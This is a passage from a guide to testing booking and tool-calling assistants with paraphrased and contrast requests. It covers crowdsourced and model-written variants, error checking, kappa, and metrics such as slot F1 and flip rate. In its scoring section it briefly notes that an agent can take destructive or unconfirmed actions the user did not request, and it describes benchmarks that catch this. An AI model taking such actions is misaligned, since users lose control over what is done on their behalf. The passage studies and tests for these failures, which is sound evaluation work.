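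Slots need different treatment because, if the ban covered slot values, writers would spend their effort inventing nicknames for places such as Florida. Larson and colleagues trained a tagger and looked only at the words around the values, banning those the tagger relied on most. They reasoned that a program can vary the values afterwards by substituting others from a list. In the Luigi's request, for example, a ban might cover "at" but not "Luigi's".

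To measure how banning words affected test scores, they took sentences from the test sets of existing datasets and had workers write three paraphrases of each, first with no banned words and then with two, four and six. They checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They trained BERT to classify intents and a smaller network to tag slots, using the original datasets. CLINC150, Facebook and Liu contain requests to assistants, and Newtable contains restaurant bookings. Slot scores are F1 scores, which fall when a tagger misses values or labels the wrong words.

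| Banned words | None | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent accuracy, ATIS | 88.2 | 55.0 | 56.7 | 51.0 |
| Intent accuracy, SNIPS | 96.9 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Intent accuracy, CLINC150 | 93.7 | 80.4 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Intent accuracy, Facebook | 77.4 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| Intent accuracy, Liu | 93.4 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 76.5 |
| Slot F1, ATIS | 92.6 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Slot F1, SNIPS | 68.3 | 73.6 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
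| Slot F1, Facebook | 93.5 | 76.0 | 47.3 | 42.9 |
| Slot F1, Newtable | 92.6 | 87.8 | 80.6 | 78.1 |

When two words were banned, BERT's score fell by 33 points on ATIS and about 9 on the median dataset. Its score on SNIPS barely changed, perhaps because that dataset's few intents are easy to tell apart. The worst result for slots was on Facebook's requests, where the tagger had to find the start and destination of a journey. Its score there fell by more than half.

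Some of these errors are due to the model, and others to the paraphrase. BERT recognised "play a sixties soundtrack" but failed on "put on a sixties soundtrack", which any music assistant should understand. It also failed on "when do i need new shoes on my car?", where the writer meant tyres, but Larson and colleagues concede that few people would say that. Another worker, who had to avoid "fraud" and "fraudulent", turned "this charge is bs" into "this charge is a mistake". A mistaken charge is arguably not fraud, so a model that chose a different intent may have been right.

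Their second experiment suggests that most of the paraphrases were reasonable. They collected requests for ten banking intents, banning certain words for some of the requests. When BERT was trained on ordinary paraphrases, it scored 99.3% on new ordinary ones and 83.6% on those written under a ban. When it was trained on paraphrases written under a ban, it scored 97.6% on new ones of that kind. BERT could hardly have learned to classify these sentences so well if most of them had been nonsense.

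Larson and colleagues noticed that paraphrases became odder as the list of banned words grew, and suggest that two may be enough. A tester with one base request can choose them without a support vector machine. After writing a few variants of the Luigi's request, the tester will see that they all contain "book" and "table". Banning both might lead to "Get four of us into Luigi's on Friday at 7." Banning "for" instead forces a new way to give the party size, such as "Book a four-person table at Luigi's on Friday at 7."

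### Giving writers a situation instead of a sentence

Showing people a situation, such as the calendar and the photo of four friends, works for variants as well as for base requests, and it leaves writers no sentence to copy. For UQV100, a collection of search queries, 263 online workers read short stories about someone who needs information. In one, a friend has come back from Britain during the outbreak of mad cow disease and is worried about their health. The workers wrote 10,835 queries for 100 such stories. Removing trivial differences left 5,744 distinct queries, or about 57 per story.

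The drawback is that the writer decides what to include. Someone who sees the calendar and the photo may write "Get us a table at Luigi's on Friday", without the time or the number of people. That request is realistic, but it belongs in a different test case because the assistant should respond with a question. The tester can sort the requests afterwards or ask the writer to include every detail in the picture. Asking for every detail makes the requests slightly less natural but saves a lot of sorting.

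The banking experiment by Larson and colleagues also included an older method that uses the most unusual paraphrases from each round as examples for the next. After training on the ordinary paraphrases, BERT scored 83.2% on requests from this method, about as low as on those written under a ban. The two methods seem to produce different kinds of variety, because training on either one left BERT weaker on the other. With the older method, each round starts from someone's rewording, so a small change of meaning can grow, and testers still need to compare every variant with the base request.

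### Could a language model write the variants?

A language model can produce a hundred paraphrases in seconds. The case for using one instead of human writers goes back to *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023), which repeated the banking experiment with the ChatGPT model of May 2023 in place of the workers, using the same example sentences and banned words. The model cost about one six-hundredth as much per paraphrase. It also used more distinct words than the workers did (1,218 against 946 without banned words, and 1,656 against 1,487 with them), and its sentence structures varied more.

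One of the researchers read every paraphrase and judged them all valid, but about 5% were odd and usually very formal. For example, ChatGPT reworded a question about when the bank opens as "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" This also changes the meaning slightly, since staff tend to arrive before the bank opens. ChatGPT avoided slang and faulty grammar, and it always kept names in the form it was given. If the example had "NY", every paraphrase did too, whereas people also wrote "New York". When told to avoid six words, ChatGPT used at least one of them in about one answer in six.

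Cegin and colleagues found that BERT did at least as well after training on ChatGPT's paraphrases as after training on people's. On ATIS, for example, it reached 87.6% with ChatGPT's paraphrases and 79.5% with people's. That result is about training data, where an odd sentence does little harm and may even help, whereas in a test it produces a failure that no user would have met. They recommended pairing ChatGPT with human writers and checkers.

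Their model is long out of date, and its habits may be too. More recent work still finds differences between what models write and what people write. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, studied language models that can search Wikipedia before they answer a question, or skip the search. The researchers had GPT-5-mini and other software reword questions in six ways, one kind of change at a time. Twelve volunteers also wrote two free rewordings each of 600 questions in all, for a total of 1,200. One of the models they tested, QwQ-32B, gave these shares of correct answers to questions that require facts from several articles:

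| Wording | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original question | 59.2% |
| Rewritten as a statement | 59.0% |
| Harder to read | 57.2% |
| Rewritten as a command | 56.4% |
| Informal | 55.2% |
| Grammatical errors | 54.6% |
| Spelling errors | 45.8% |
| Written by people | 43.4% |

Rewordings written by people lowered the system's performance more than spelling scrambled by a program. They were shorter than the other versions, and a language model gave their words a much lower probability. Testing with GPT-5-mini's tidy rewordings would have overstated the system's robustness.

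The size of the gap is uncertain. In another set of runs, the same model lost only about four points on people's rewordings, from 61.0% to 57.1%. The volunteers reworded 100 questions from each dataset while the software reworded 500, so the mix of questions may account for part of the difference. Some of the volunteers' rewordings also changed the question. One original begins "Which film has the director born earlier", and the volunteer's version begins "Who was born first director of". This changes the correct answer from a film to a person, so a system could answer the new question correctly and still be marked wrong. The volunteers were also unlike typical users, since they were young researchers, most of them from language processing, who had seen the correct answer before they wrote.

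Language models also write queries containing terms that a person would learn from the search results. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, gave the stories from UQV100 to eight language models and collected 77,004 queries. One query for the story about mad cow disease was "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Nobody who had only read the story wrote anything like that. An automatic count classed about 7% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries as this type, although human checkers agreed with only about two thirds of the cases they reviewed. Explicitly telling the models to avoid such terms reduced their number but did not eliminate them. Choosing among the finished queries removed 99% of the terms that the automatic count had flagged.

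A model that has read a booking assistant's function definitions might write "Create a reservation with a party size of four." Users don't know that the slot is called `party_size`. A tester who uses a model to write variants should therefore give it the base request or the situation, but not the definitions.

Better methods can make model-written requests more varied. Greenstein and colleagues have a model propose several requests, keep those that add most to the collection's variety, and use the scores to write better instructions for the next round. A separate check rejects unrealistic requests. The resulting requests were more varied than the hand-curated ones in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) tries another approach for web searches, having the model write as different kinds of people. It warns that generated queries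 that score well don't necessarily represent real users. Variety is easy to measure, but checking whether the requests are realistic requires comparing them with what people say.

### Dividing the work

Price matters most when there are too many items to paraphrase by hand. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers 53,966 benchmark questions, and automatic paraphrasing is the obvious choice for that many. A suite of 30 base requests with six variants each has only 180 variants, which would cost nine dollars at the five cents each that Larson and colleagues paid. A model would save nearly all of that, but someone still has to read every variant, which takes more time than the nine dollars would suggest.

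For a small suite, it makes sense to have people write before they see the model's suggestions, because they will copy from those just as they copy from an example. Two or three people can write from a situation, then write again with two words banned. They are likely to supply the abbreviations, nicknames, slang and real mistakes that ChatGPT left out in 2023. It helps if the tester knows the writers, because strangers paid for human wording may submit a model's wording instead. Cegin and colleagues cite an estimate that a third or more of online workers' texts came from language models in 2023.

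The model can then write the variants that people missed. If nobody wrote a formal version of the Luigi's request or put the date first, the tester can ask the model for that, get ten suggestions and keep one. Models are well suited to these single-change variants, which people find tedious to write. The tester should also record who or what wrote each variant. If the assistant passes nearly all of the model's variants but fails many of the people's, the overall pass rate will depend on how many of each the suite contains.

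## Checking paraphrases and adding requests that differ in meaning

Whoever checks the variants before they go into the suite needs a standard for what counts as the same request.

### When two wordings are the same request

Researchers have never agreed on a general definition of a paraphrase. In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) identified 25 tasks called paraphrasing, from simplifying a text to disguising its author, which differ in how much of the meaning they must preserve. When a text is adapted for readers in another region, for example, a pound of rice for a dollar may become half a kilo for €1.50, but a change like that would be a mistake in a request to an assistant.

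For testing, it is more useful to count two wordings as equivalent if a competent listener would take the same action with the same details. For the Luigi's request, the listener could be an experienced booking clerk who knows everything in the test record, including the date and the restaurant's opening hours.

Under this standard, the same two sentences can be equivalent for one assistant and not for another. *A Study of Incorrect Paraphrases in Crowdsourced User Utterances* (Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard, Benatallah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user's question about whether the office burglar alarms are malfunctioning, which a writer rewords as "Are the office alarms working?" An assistant that replies "They're all working" can give the same answer to both questions, but one that can only reply yes or no has to give opposite answers.

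"Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday evening" is easy to mistake for a variant of the Luigi's request, but it replaces "at 7" with "evening", so the clerk no longer knows when to book. Luigi's is open from 17:00 to 23:00, so the clerk would ask for a time or offer some. A rewording with "on Friday evening at 7" would be a variant.

"Is there a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7?" could be a question or a request. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, proposed that a speaker may want a reply to both the literal and the indirect meaning, or may intend the literal question only as a formality. The literal question in "Can you book a table?" is nearly always a formality, but someone who asks whether there is a table may want to know before deciding. A good clerk would say "Yes, there is. Shall I book it?", which suits both readings. Booking at once could commit the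 user to a table they don't want. The sentence therefore belongs in its own test case, where the assistant is expected to answer without making a reservation.

Writers easily leave out a detail because they already know it. "Get us into Luigi's on Friday at 7" sounds complete to a writer who knows that four people are coming, but the clerk would have to ask how many. The writer can, however, leave out "a table", because the clerk would assume that four people going to a restaurant want one.

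Politeness can make an instruction sound optional. Taken literally, "If it's not too much trouble, you might book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7" leaves the decision to the assistant. Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, concluded from experiments that people ordinarily work out both the literal and the indirect meaning of a polite request. A clerk would notice the courtesy and book the table. With "Maybe the four of us should try Luigi's on Friday at 7", however, the user may only be thinking aloud. The record for the booking request allows the assistant to ask for confirmation, but this sentence should require it, so it needs a separate record too.

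### How often paraphrases go wrong

Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues measured this with 40 requests to services such as Yelp, Spotify and Gmail. They asked online workers in English-speaking countries to write three paraphrases at a time and to keep the slot values, which the form highlighted. The form rejected empty answers, repeats and any paraphrase that left out a slot value. The result was 6,000 paraphrases, or 150 per request. Two of the researchers sorted the problems into five categories:

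| Category | Original request | Worker's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | "Estimate the taxi fare from the airport to home" | "Tell me about the far from airport to home" |
| Linguistic error | The same taxi request | "How much for taxi from airport to home" |
| Semantic error | "Is the TV in the house off?" | "Can you turn off the TV in the house if it's on?" |
| Misunderstood task | The same taxi request | "Airport to home is $50" |
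| Cheating | "Create a public playlist named NewPlaylist" | "Public saw many NewPlaylist this year" |

Other workers then labelled every paraphrase. Their labels agreed only weakly, so two of the researchers reviewed them to resolve the disagreements. Only 61% of the paraphrases were finally labelled "correct". Some of the rest had several problems. For instance, all 24 paraphrases written in another language also counted as cheating.

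Some of that 39% would still be useful in a test. A taxi dispatcher would understand "How much for taxi from airport to home", and Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues want such sentences in training data because real users write them. In a test suite, this sentence would be a legitimate variant with a grammatical slip. But the semantic errors and most of the cheating would spoil a test, because they change the expected result or leave no sensible one.

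The cheating also shows that checking only the slot values is not enough. The form accepted the sentence about "many NewPlaylist" because it contains the playlist's name. Other cheats added stray letters to the original or deleted a few words each time. Such cheating is much easier to see when all of one writer's paraphrases are side by side.

Some paraphrasing errors are preventable. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, labelled 2,600 paraphrases by hand and found that the examples and the prompt sentence significantly affected how many were correct. If several writers make the same mistake, the tester should probably check the instructions first.

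### How well software finds the errors

Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues also tried to detect the errors automatically. They used existing spelling, grammar and language checkers, and trained classifiers on 38 measurements, including shared words, similarity of meaning and the time a worker took. They tested the classifiers on requests that were not in the training data. Precision is the share of flagged paraphrases that really have the problem, and recall is the share of paraphrases with the problem that the tool flags. These are the tools with the best balance of the two:

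| Problem | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | LanguageTool | 63% | 73% |
| Grammar and word choice | Ginger | 32% | 26% |
| Wrong language | DetectLanguage with an added rule | 91% | 100% |
| Answering the request | Decision tree | 53% | 35% |
| Changed meaning | Decision tree | 38% | 28% |
| Cheating | Random forest | 84% | 55% |
| Any of these | Random forest | 78% | 55% |

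The rule added to DetectLanguage treats a sentence as foreign only if it has at least two spelling errors. It raised precision from 34% to 91%. No similarly simple rule worked for detecting changes of meaning, which matter most in a test. The decision tree missed nearly three quarters of these changes, and most of the paraphrases it flagged had kept their meaning. Another classifier found 78% of the changes, but only 17% of the paraphrases it flagged had changed in meaning.

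These tools are from 2019, and newer ones are better at comparing meanings. In *Error Types in Transformer-Based Paraphrasing Models*, Berro, Benatallah and colleagues trained a BERT model on 5,880 labelled machine-written paraphrases, and its labels agreed well with people's. Researchers now often use a large language model for this check, as Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) did in *Lost in the Request*. Two of them also labelled 120 variants by hand. There is little alternative to using a model when there are thousands of variants to check, but the model may misread a sentence in the same way as the assistant under test and so accept a bad variant.

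### A checking procedure

The check works best if the person doing it doesn't know what the answer is supposed to be:

1. A program looks in each variant for an accepted form of every slot value, such as "four" or "4", and flags any that are missing or extra.
2. A second person reads the variant without seeing the base request. They get the clock, account, restaurant directory and list of functions from the record, and write down the expected result, including any question the assistant should ask.
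3. The tester compares this result with the one in the record and keeps the variant if they match.
4. If they don't match, the tester discards the variant or turns it into a different test, often one that expects a clarifying question.

Hiding the base request from the second person matters because somebody who has just read "for four" will easily overlook that a variant leaves it out. Asking for the expected result also gives the tester more information than asking "Do these mean the same?", because the tester can see what is wrong if the second person writes "party size: unknown".

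If the second person sees ten variants of the Luigi's request in a row, they will soon guess that all of them mean the same thing. The tester can avoid this by mixing variants of different base requests and spreading each group over several checkers. Including some requests with a different meaning also helps.

Programs and people catch different errors. For *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), people checked paraphrased conversations for meaning and fluency, while a pattern-matching program checked that every placeholder was still there. A program is more reliable than a tired reader at detecting that "Friday" is missing. It will also flag "Book a table for two, no, four", where the extra number is deliberate, so someone should review a flagged paraphrase before rejecting it.

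How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected questions with known answers for *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*. They generally had two people answer each question and discarded it if the answers differed. Discarding is the right choice for a variant that is merely clumsy, since a replacement costs a few cents. But users do write requests that can be read two ways, and a tester who discards every doubtful wording will end up with a suite that has no such requests.

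If both readings are reasonable, the wording makes a good clarification test. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) includes tests in which a user's message could refer to either of two steps. The agent should ask which one the user means before carrying out either, and any booking counts as an unrequested action.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two people check the same variants independently, the tester can measure how far they agree. The simple percentage can mislead, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

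$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of variants on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each accepted variants at their usual rate without looking at them. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than by chance.

Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 20 variants:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
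|---|---|---|
| Ann accepts | 14 | 2 |
| Ann rejects | 1 | 3 |

Ann and Ben agree on 17 of the 20 variants, so $p_o = 0.85$. Ann accepts 16 (80%) and Ben accepts 15 (75%). By chance, both would accept $0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$ of the variants and both would reject $0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, so $p_e = 0.65$. Kappa is $(0.85 - 0.65) / (1 - 0.65)$, or about 0.57.

Now suppose that they both accept 17 variants, disagree on the same number as before and never both reject the same variant. They still agree on 85%, but Ann now accepts 19 and Ben 18, so $p_e$ rises to 0.86 and kappa falls to about −0.07.

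Yaghoub-Zadeh-Fard and colleagues report high kappas, from 0.83 for semantic errors to 1.00 for translations. In a small suite with good writers, kappa can vary widely because there are few bad variants, and if both checkers accept everything, the formula divides zero by zero, so it's best to give the table of counts as well. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the checkers are right, since both may have misread the same sentence.

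### Why variants are not enough

Testing with paraphrases alone can't catch an assistant that would book the same table whatever anyone asked. Models make a milder version of this error when they respond to a familiar-looking request and miss the word that changes its meaning.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six language models 50 programming problems from a popular practice site with key words swapped, such as "max" for "min". They ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed had ignored the change. Only 54% of the programs failed. This rose to about two thirds when the researchers also replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one, so the original name had been leading some models to the familiar solution. Even these figures may overstate how often the models followed the change, because they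 failed on 8–15% of the problems before any change. The models date from 2025 and their training data presumably included many of the problems, so the rates don't apply to restaurant bookings.

Training a model only to ignore rewording can make this worse. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training BERT on sentences with synonyms swapped in cut the rate at which synonyms could fool it from 37% to 11%. But the rate at which antonyms could fool it, leaving its answer unchanged when it should have changed, rose from 57% to 63%. Training on both kinds of change lowered the antonym rate to about 35%, although the synonym rate was about 26%, higher than with synonym training alone. A developer who tunes an assistant only on variants could cause the same kind of damage without seeing it in the test results.

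### Contrast requests

A contrast request is worded much like the base request but should get a different result. The idea of testing dialogue systems in both directions goes back at least to Niu and Bansal (2018), who in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* made "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change" edits. For an assistant, there are four useful ways to make one:

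- Change the action, for example from booking a table to checking whether there is one.
- Add or remove a negation.
- Swap the roles of two slots. In "from Detroit to Orlando", the two cities can change places. In the Luigi's request, the two numbers can.
- Change a required detail, or leave it out.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests whether models adjust when a user revises a request. Its three rules for these revisions also work for adding requests that differ in meaning: the change must be clear, only one requirement may change, and there must be a way to check the new result.

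The edit can be as small as one preposition, as in Zhang and colleagues' questions about where the Titanic's maiden voyage started from and where it was going to. A question-answering system answered 43% of standard test questions correctly but only 20–25% of questions like these, even though it had been trained on the questions they were edited from. This was mainly because its search component fetched largely the same passages for the original and edited questions.

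Negated requests are the hardest to write naturally. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model edit the questions, it often just added "not" or a word like "first", and the edited questions usually had no answer. "Don't book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7" is also a poor edit, because few people would start a conversation by forbidding something they hadn't asked for. Adding "yet" makes the request believable.

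### What contrast sets found

The best-known study of this approach is Gardner, Basmova and colleagues' *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Researchers who knew ten language datasets well, mostly their creators, edited test examples by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. In a task about the order of events, for example, replacing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" with "before she was picked" reverses the order. Most edits took one to three minutes, but those to grammatical analyses took about 15.

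The group measured each model's score on the original examples and on the edited ones. It also measured contrast consistency, which is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. These are six of the ten results, in percent:

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
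| Judging whether an argument supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Comparing a sentence with two photos (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Finding what a phrase belongs to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to slots. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The model nearly always chose the same word in both sentences of such a pair, so it could rarely get both right. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it always took the number after "for" as the party size, even in "Book Luigi's for 7 on Friday, four people", where 7 is the time.

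Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets to check whether the edited examples were simply harder. Nobody answered examples they had edited. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading task where the model's score fell by 15.1 points.

The consistency figures are not comparable between rows, because a BoolQ set has about five edited questions and an IMDb set has one. The models are also several generations old. The method is less dated, including the advice to write the edits without looking at a model's answers. A tester who keeps adjusting contrast requests until the assistant fails will collect that assistant's quirks, which are of little use for testing the next version. Gardner and colleagues also caution that contrast sets can reveal faults but can't prove there are none, because nobody can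 write every possible edit.

### A complete group for the Luigi's request

The group below uses the record for the base request, with the same clock, account and functions. The restaurant directory also needs a free table for six on Friday at 19:00, so that an assistant that correctly understands a request for six people can book it.

| Role | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Base request | "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | One new reservation: Luigi's, 4 people, 2026-12-11, 19:00 |
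| Variant | "Reserve a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Same |
| Variant | "Can you get us into Luigi's on Friday at 7? There are four of us." | Same |
| Variant | "table for four luigi's friday 7" | Same |
| Variant | "If it's not too much trouble, you might book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Same |
| Variant | "Four of us would love to eat at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Same |
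| Contrast: action | "Check for a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Says that there is one; no new reservation |
| Contrast: negation | "Don't book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7 yet." | Agrees to wait; no new reservation |
| Contrast: roles | "Book a table for seven at Luigi's on Friday at 4." | Says that Luigi's is closed at 4; no new reservation |
| Contrast: changed detail | "Book a table for six at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | One new reservation, for 6 people |
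| Contrast: missing detail | "Book a table at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | Asks how many people; after "Four", the same reservation as the base request |

The Bella's reservation has to stay as it is in every row, and each run starts from the same saved state.

The swapped numbers make a weaker test than they could, because 4 o'clock is outside opening hours. If the assistant fails, it might have mixed up the numbers, or it might have read them correctly and then handled the closed restaurant badly. A base request for six people at 8 would avoid this problem, because its contrast request, for eight people at 6, is also possible at Luigi's. Test writers can consider such swaps when they choose the slot values.

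A request to cancel the table at Luigi's would also be a good contrast, but it needs a different starting state, because the account in the record has no reservation there.

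## Scoring responses and comparing wordings

Running the Luigi's group gives the tester eleven responses, one for each wording in the table. The tester has to decide first whether each response is right, and then whether any failures were due to the wording or to chance.

### Scoring each request

Intent accuracy is the share of requests for which the assistant chose the expected intent:

$$\text{intent accuracy} = \frac{\text{requests with the right intent}}{\text{all requests}}$$

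Slot F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), here for slot values. If $C$ is the number of correct values, $G$ the number the assistant gave and $E$ the number expected, then

$$P = \frac{C}{G}, \qquad R = \frac{C}{E}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2C}{G+E}$$

A value counts as correct only if it is complete and in the right slot, so "San" for "San Jose" is an error. Suppose a tagger labels two variants of the Luigi's request like this:

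| Variant | Expected values | Values the tagger gave | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We haven't all been out since June, so book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7." | 4 | 5: four, Luigi's, Friday, 7, and June as a second date | 4 |
| "Can you get us into Luigi's on Friday at 7? There are four of us." | 4 | 2: Luigi's, Friday | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Precision is 6/7, or 86%, and recall is 6/8, or 75%. Slot F1 is 12/15, or 80%. These scores use the usual method of adding up the values over all requests first, rather than averaging one F1 score per request. Tool-call arguments can be counted the same way, and a made-up argument lowers precision.

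Whole-request accuracy is the share of requests for which the intent and every slot value are right, with nothing missing or added. If the assistant acts on requests, the final state must be right too. If the assistant chose `book_table` both times in the example, intent accuracy would be 100% and slot F1 would be 80%, but whole-request accuracy would be zero because neither user would get the right table. Whole-request accuracy is therefore the best basis for a pass or fail, while intent accuracy and slot F1 help to find the cause of a failure. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for tool calls, applies the same strict rule to requests that need several calls.

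### Comparing two wordings

Now suppose the tester has 100 base requests with one variant each, and runs both wordings once:

| | Variant succeeds | Variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base request succeeds | 81 | 11 |
| Base request fails | 3 | 5 |

The base requests succeed in 92 cases and the variants in 84. Write $b$ for the number of pairs in which only the base request succeeds, $c$ for the number in which only the variant does, and $n$ for the number of pairs. Then

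$$\text{paired drop} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{11-3}{100} = 8 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n} = \frac{11+3}{100} = 14\%$$

The drop measures how much worse the assistant does on the variants overall, while the flip rate measures how often the two wordings lead to different outcomes. If seven of the 14 flips had gone in each direction, the drop would have been zero, but one user in seven would still have got a different outcome by wording the request differently.

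Many researchers report a relative drop, which here is 8/92, or 8.7%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the accuracy on paraphrases by the accuracy on the original wording and cap the result at 1, which gives 0.91 here. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in these figures too, so the flip rate is also worth reporting.

When a test case has several variants, group accuracy is the share of test cases in which every wording succeeds. With $G$ test cases, and $y_{gj}$ equal to 1 if wording $j$ of case $g$ succeeds and 0 if it fails,

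$$\text{group accuracy} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\prod_{j} y_{gj}$$

Group accuracy for the 100 pairs is 81%. It falls as groups get larger. If every wording had an independent 95% chance of success, group accuracy would be 90% for groups of two and 74% for groups of six, so a comparison between two assistants is fair only if both get the same groups. Gardner and colleagues calculated contrast consistency the same way, using edited examples instead of variants. Contrast requests are worth reporting separately because they reveal a different kind of error.

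### Matching slot values

All these measures require a person or program to decide whether a slot value is right. If a program compares the characters, "7 pm" doesn't match "19:00". The usual remedy is normalisation, which converts both values to one form before comparing them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) scores tool calls this way. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, convert digits written as text into numbers, so that a model isn't marked wrong for writing "4" instead of 4.

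Normalisation can also make different values match. A rule that drops everything after a comma makes "Miami, Florida" match "Miami", but it also makes "Portland, Oregon" match "Portland, Maine".

Some programs compare the values with the request to catch any that the model made up. *RGFC* (2026) includes such a check, which ignores capitals and looks for numbers as digits. For the Luigi's request, it would find the restaurant's name but not the party size of 4, the date 2026-12-11 or the time 19:00, although all of them are correct. The check is therefore useful for flagging suspicious values but not reliable enough to decide whether they are wrong.

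A list of accepted values, such as "Luigi's" and "Luigi's Restaurant", is more precise. But nobody thinks of every correct form, and the next part of this section describes how much damage a short list can do.

Comparing the final state avoids much of the problem. If the reservation list shows a table for four at Luigi's on 11 December at 19:00, it doesn't matter how the assistant wrote the time. In *τ-bench*, the forerunner of *τ²-Bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare the database at the end of a conversation with the one they expect. They concede that an agent can reach the right state improperly, for example by returning an order without the customer's confirmation. The final state also doesn't show whether the assistant answered a question correctly, so they also search the replies for required details such as a price.

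Checks on tool calls can also miss unwanted actions. According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), the Berkeley leaderboard's checker doesn't count calls beyond the expected ones. *CAREFUL-Bench* replays the calls and fails a conversation if the assistant takes a destructive action the user didn't ask for or makes the same change twice.

Requiring each call to match a fixed list has the opposite fault. In Noorain and colleagues' tasks, each step used the output of the one before, so after a mistake a model no longer had the numbers needed to match the list. Across all the models and tasks, none of the 869 steps that came after a mistake counted as correct. Noorain and colleagues then judged each step by whether it followed correctly from the number the model had. By that standard, the two models with the most data were only 15% and 32% less accurate after a mistake than before one.

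The last option is to have a language model judge whether two values mean the same thing. *UniACE* (2026) includes instructions that allow such a judge to accept a number written as text but require the exact function name and the right number of calls. A judge can recognize that "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida" are the same place, but it can also accept a wrong value that looks plausible or give different verdicts on the same value. *PluginEval* counts a request as failed if its judge breaks down, although it records these cases separately. In a paraphrase test, it's best to show the judge only the expected and actual values. A judge that also reads the request may be more lenient with some wordings than with others, which would look like an effect of wording on the assistant.

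For a small suite, a person can read every mismatch. They should also read a sample of the passes, because reviewing only the failures can't find wrong results that the scoring accepted, so it can only raise the score. In *Forethought* (2026), for example, three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing cases that systems had failed, mostly to find correct results that the Berkeley leaderboard's scoring had rejected.

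### A drop that came mostly from the scoring

While testing how well language models cope with rewording, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found a fault in the scoring. They took 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and used Llama 3.1 70B to paraphrase each one. One of the two researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found no change of meaning. They gave the original requests and the paraphrases to nine models and scored the tool calls with the leaderboard's method, which Patil and colleagues call abstract syntax tree evaluation. This method splits a call into the function's name and its arguments and compares these with the expected ones, without running the function.

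These are the shares of correct calls. The relative drops follow from the published scores:

| Model | Original request | Paraphrase | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.5% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.9% |
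| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 76.5% | 17.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 18.5% |

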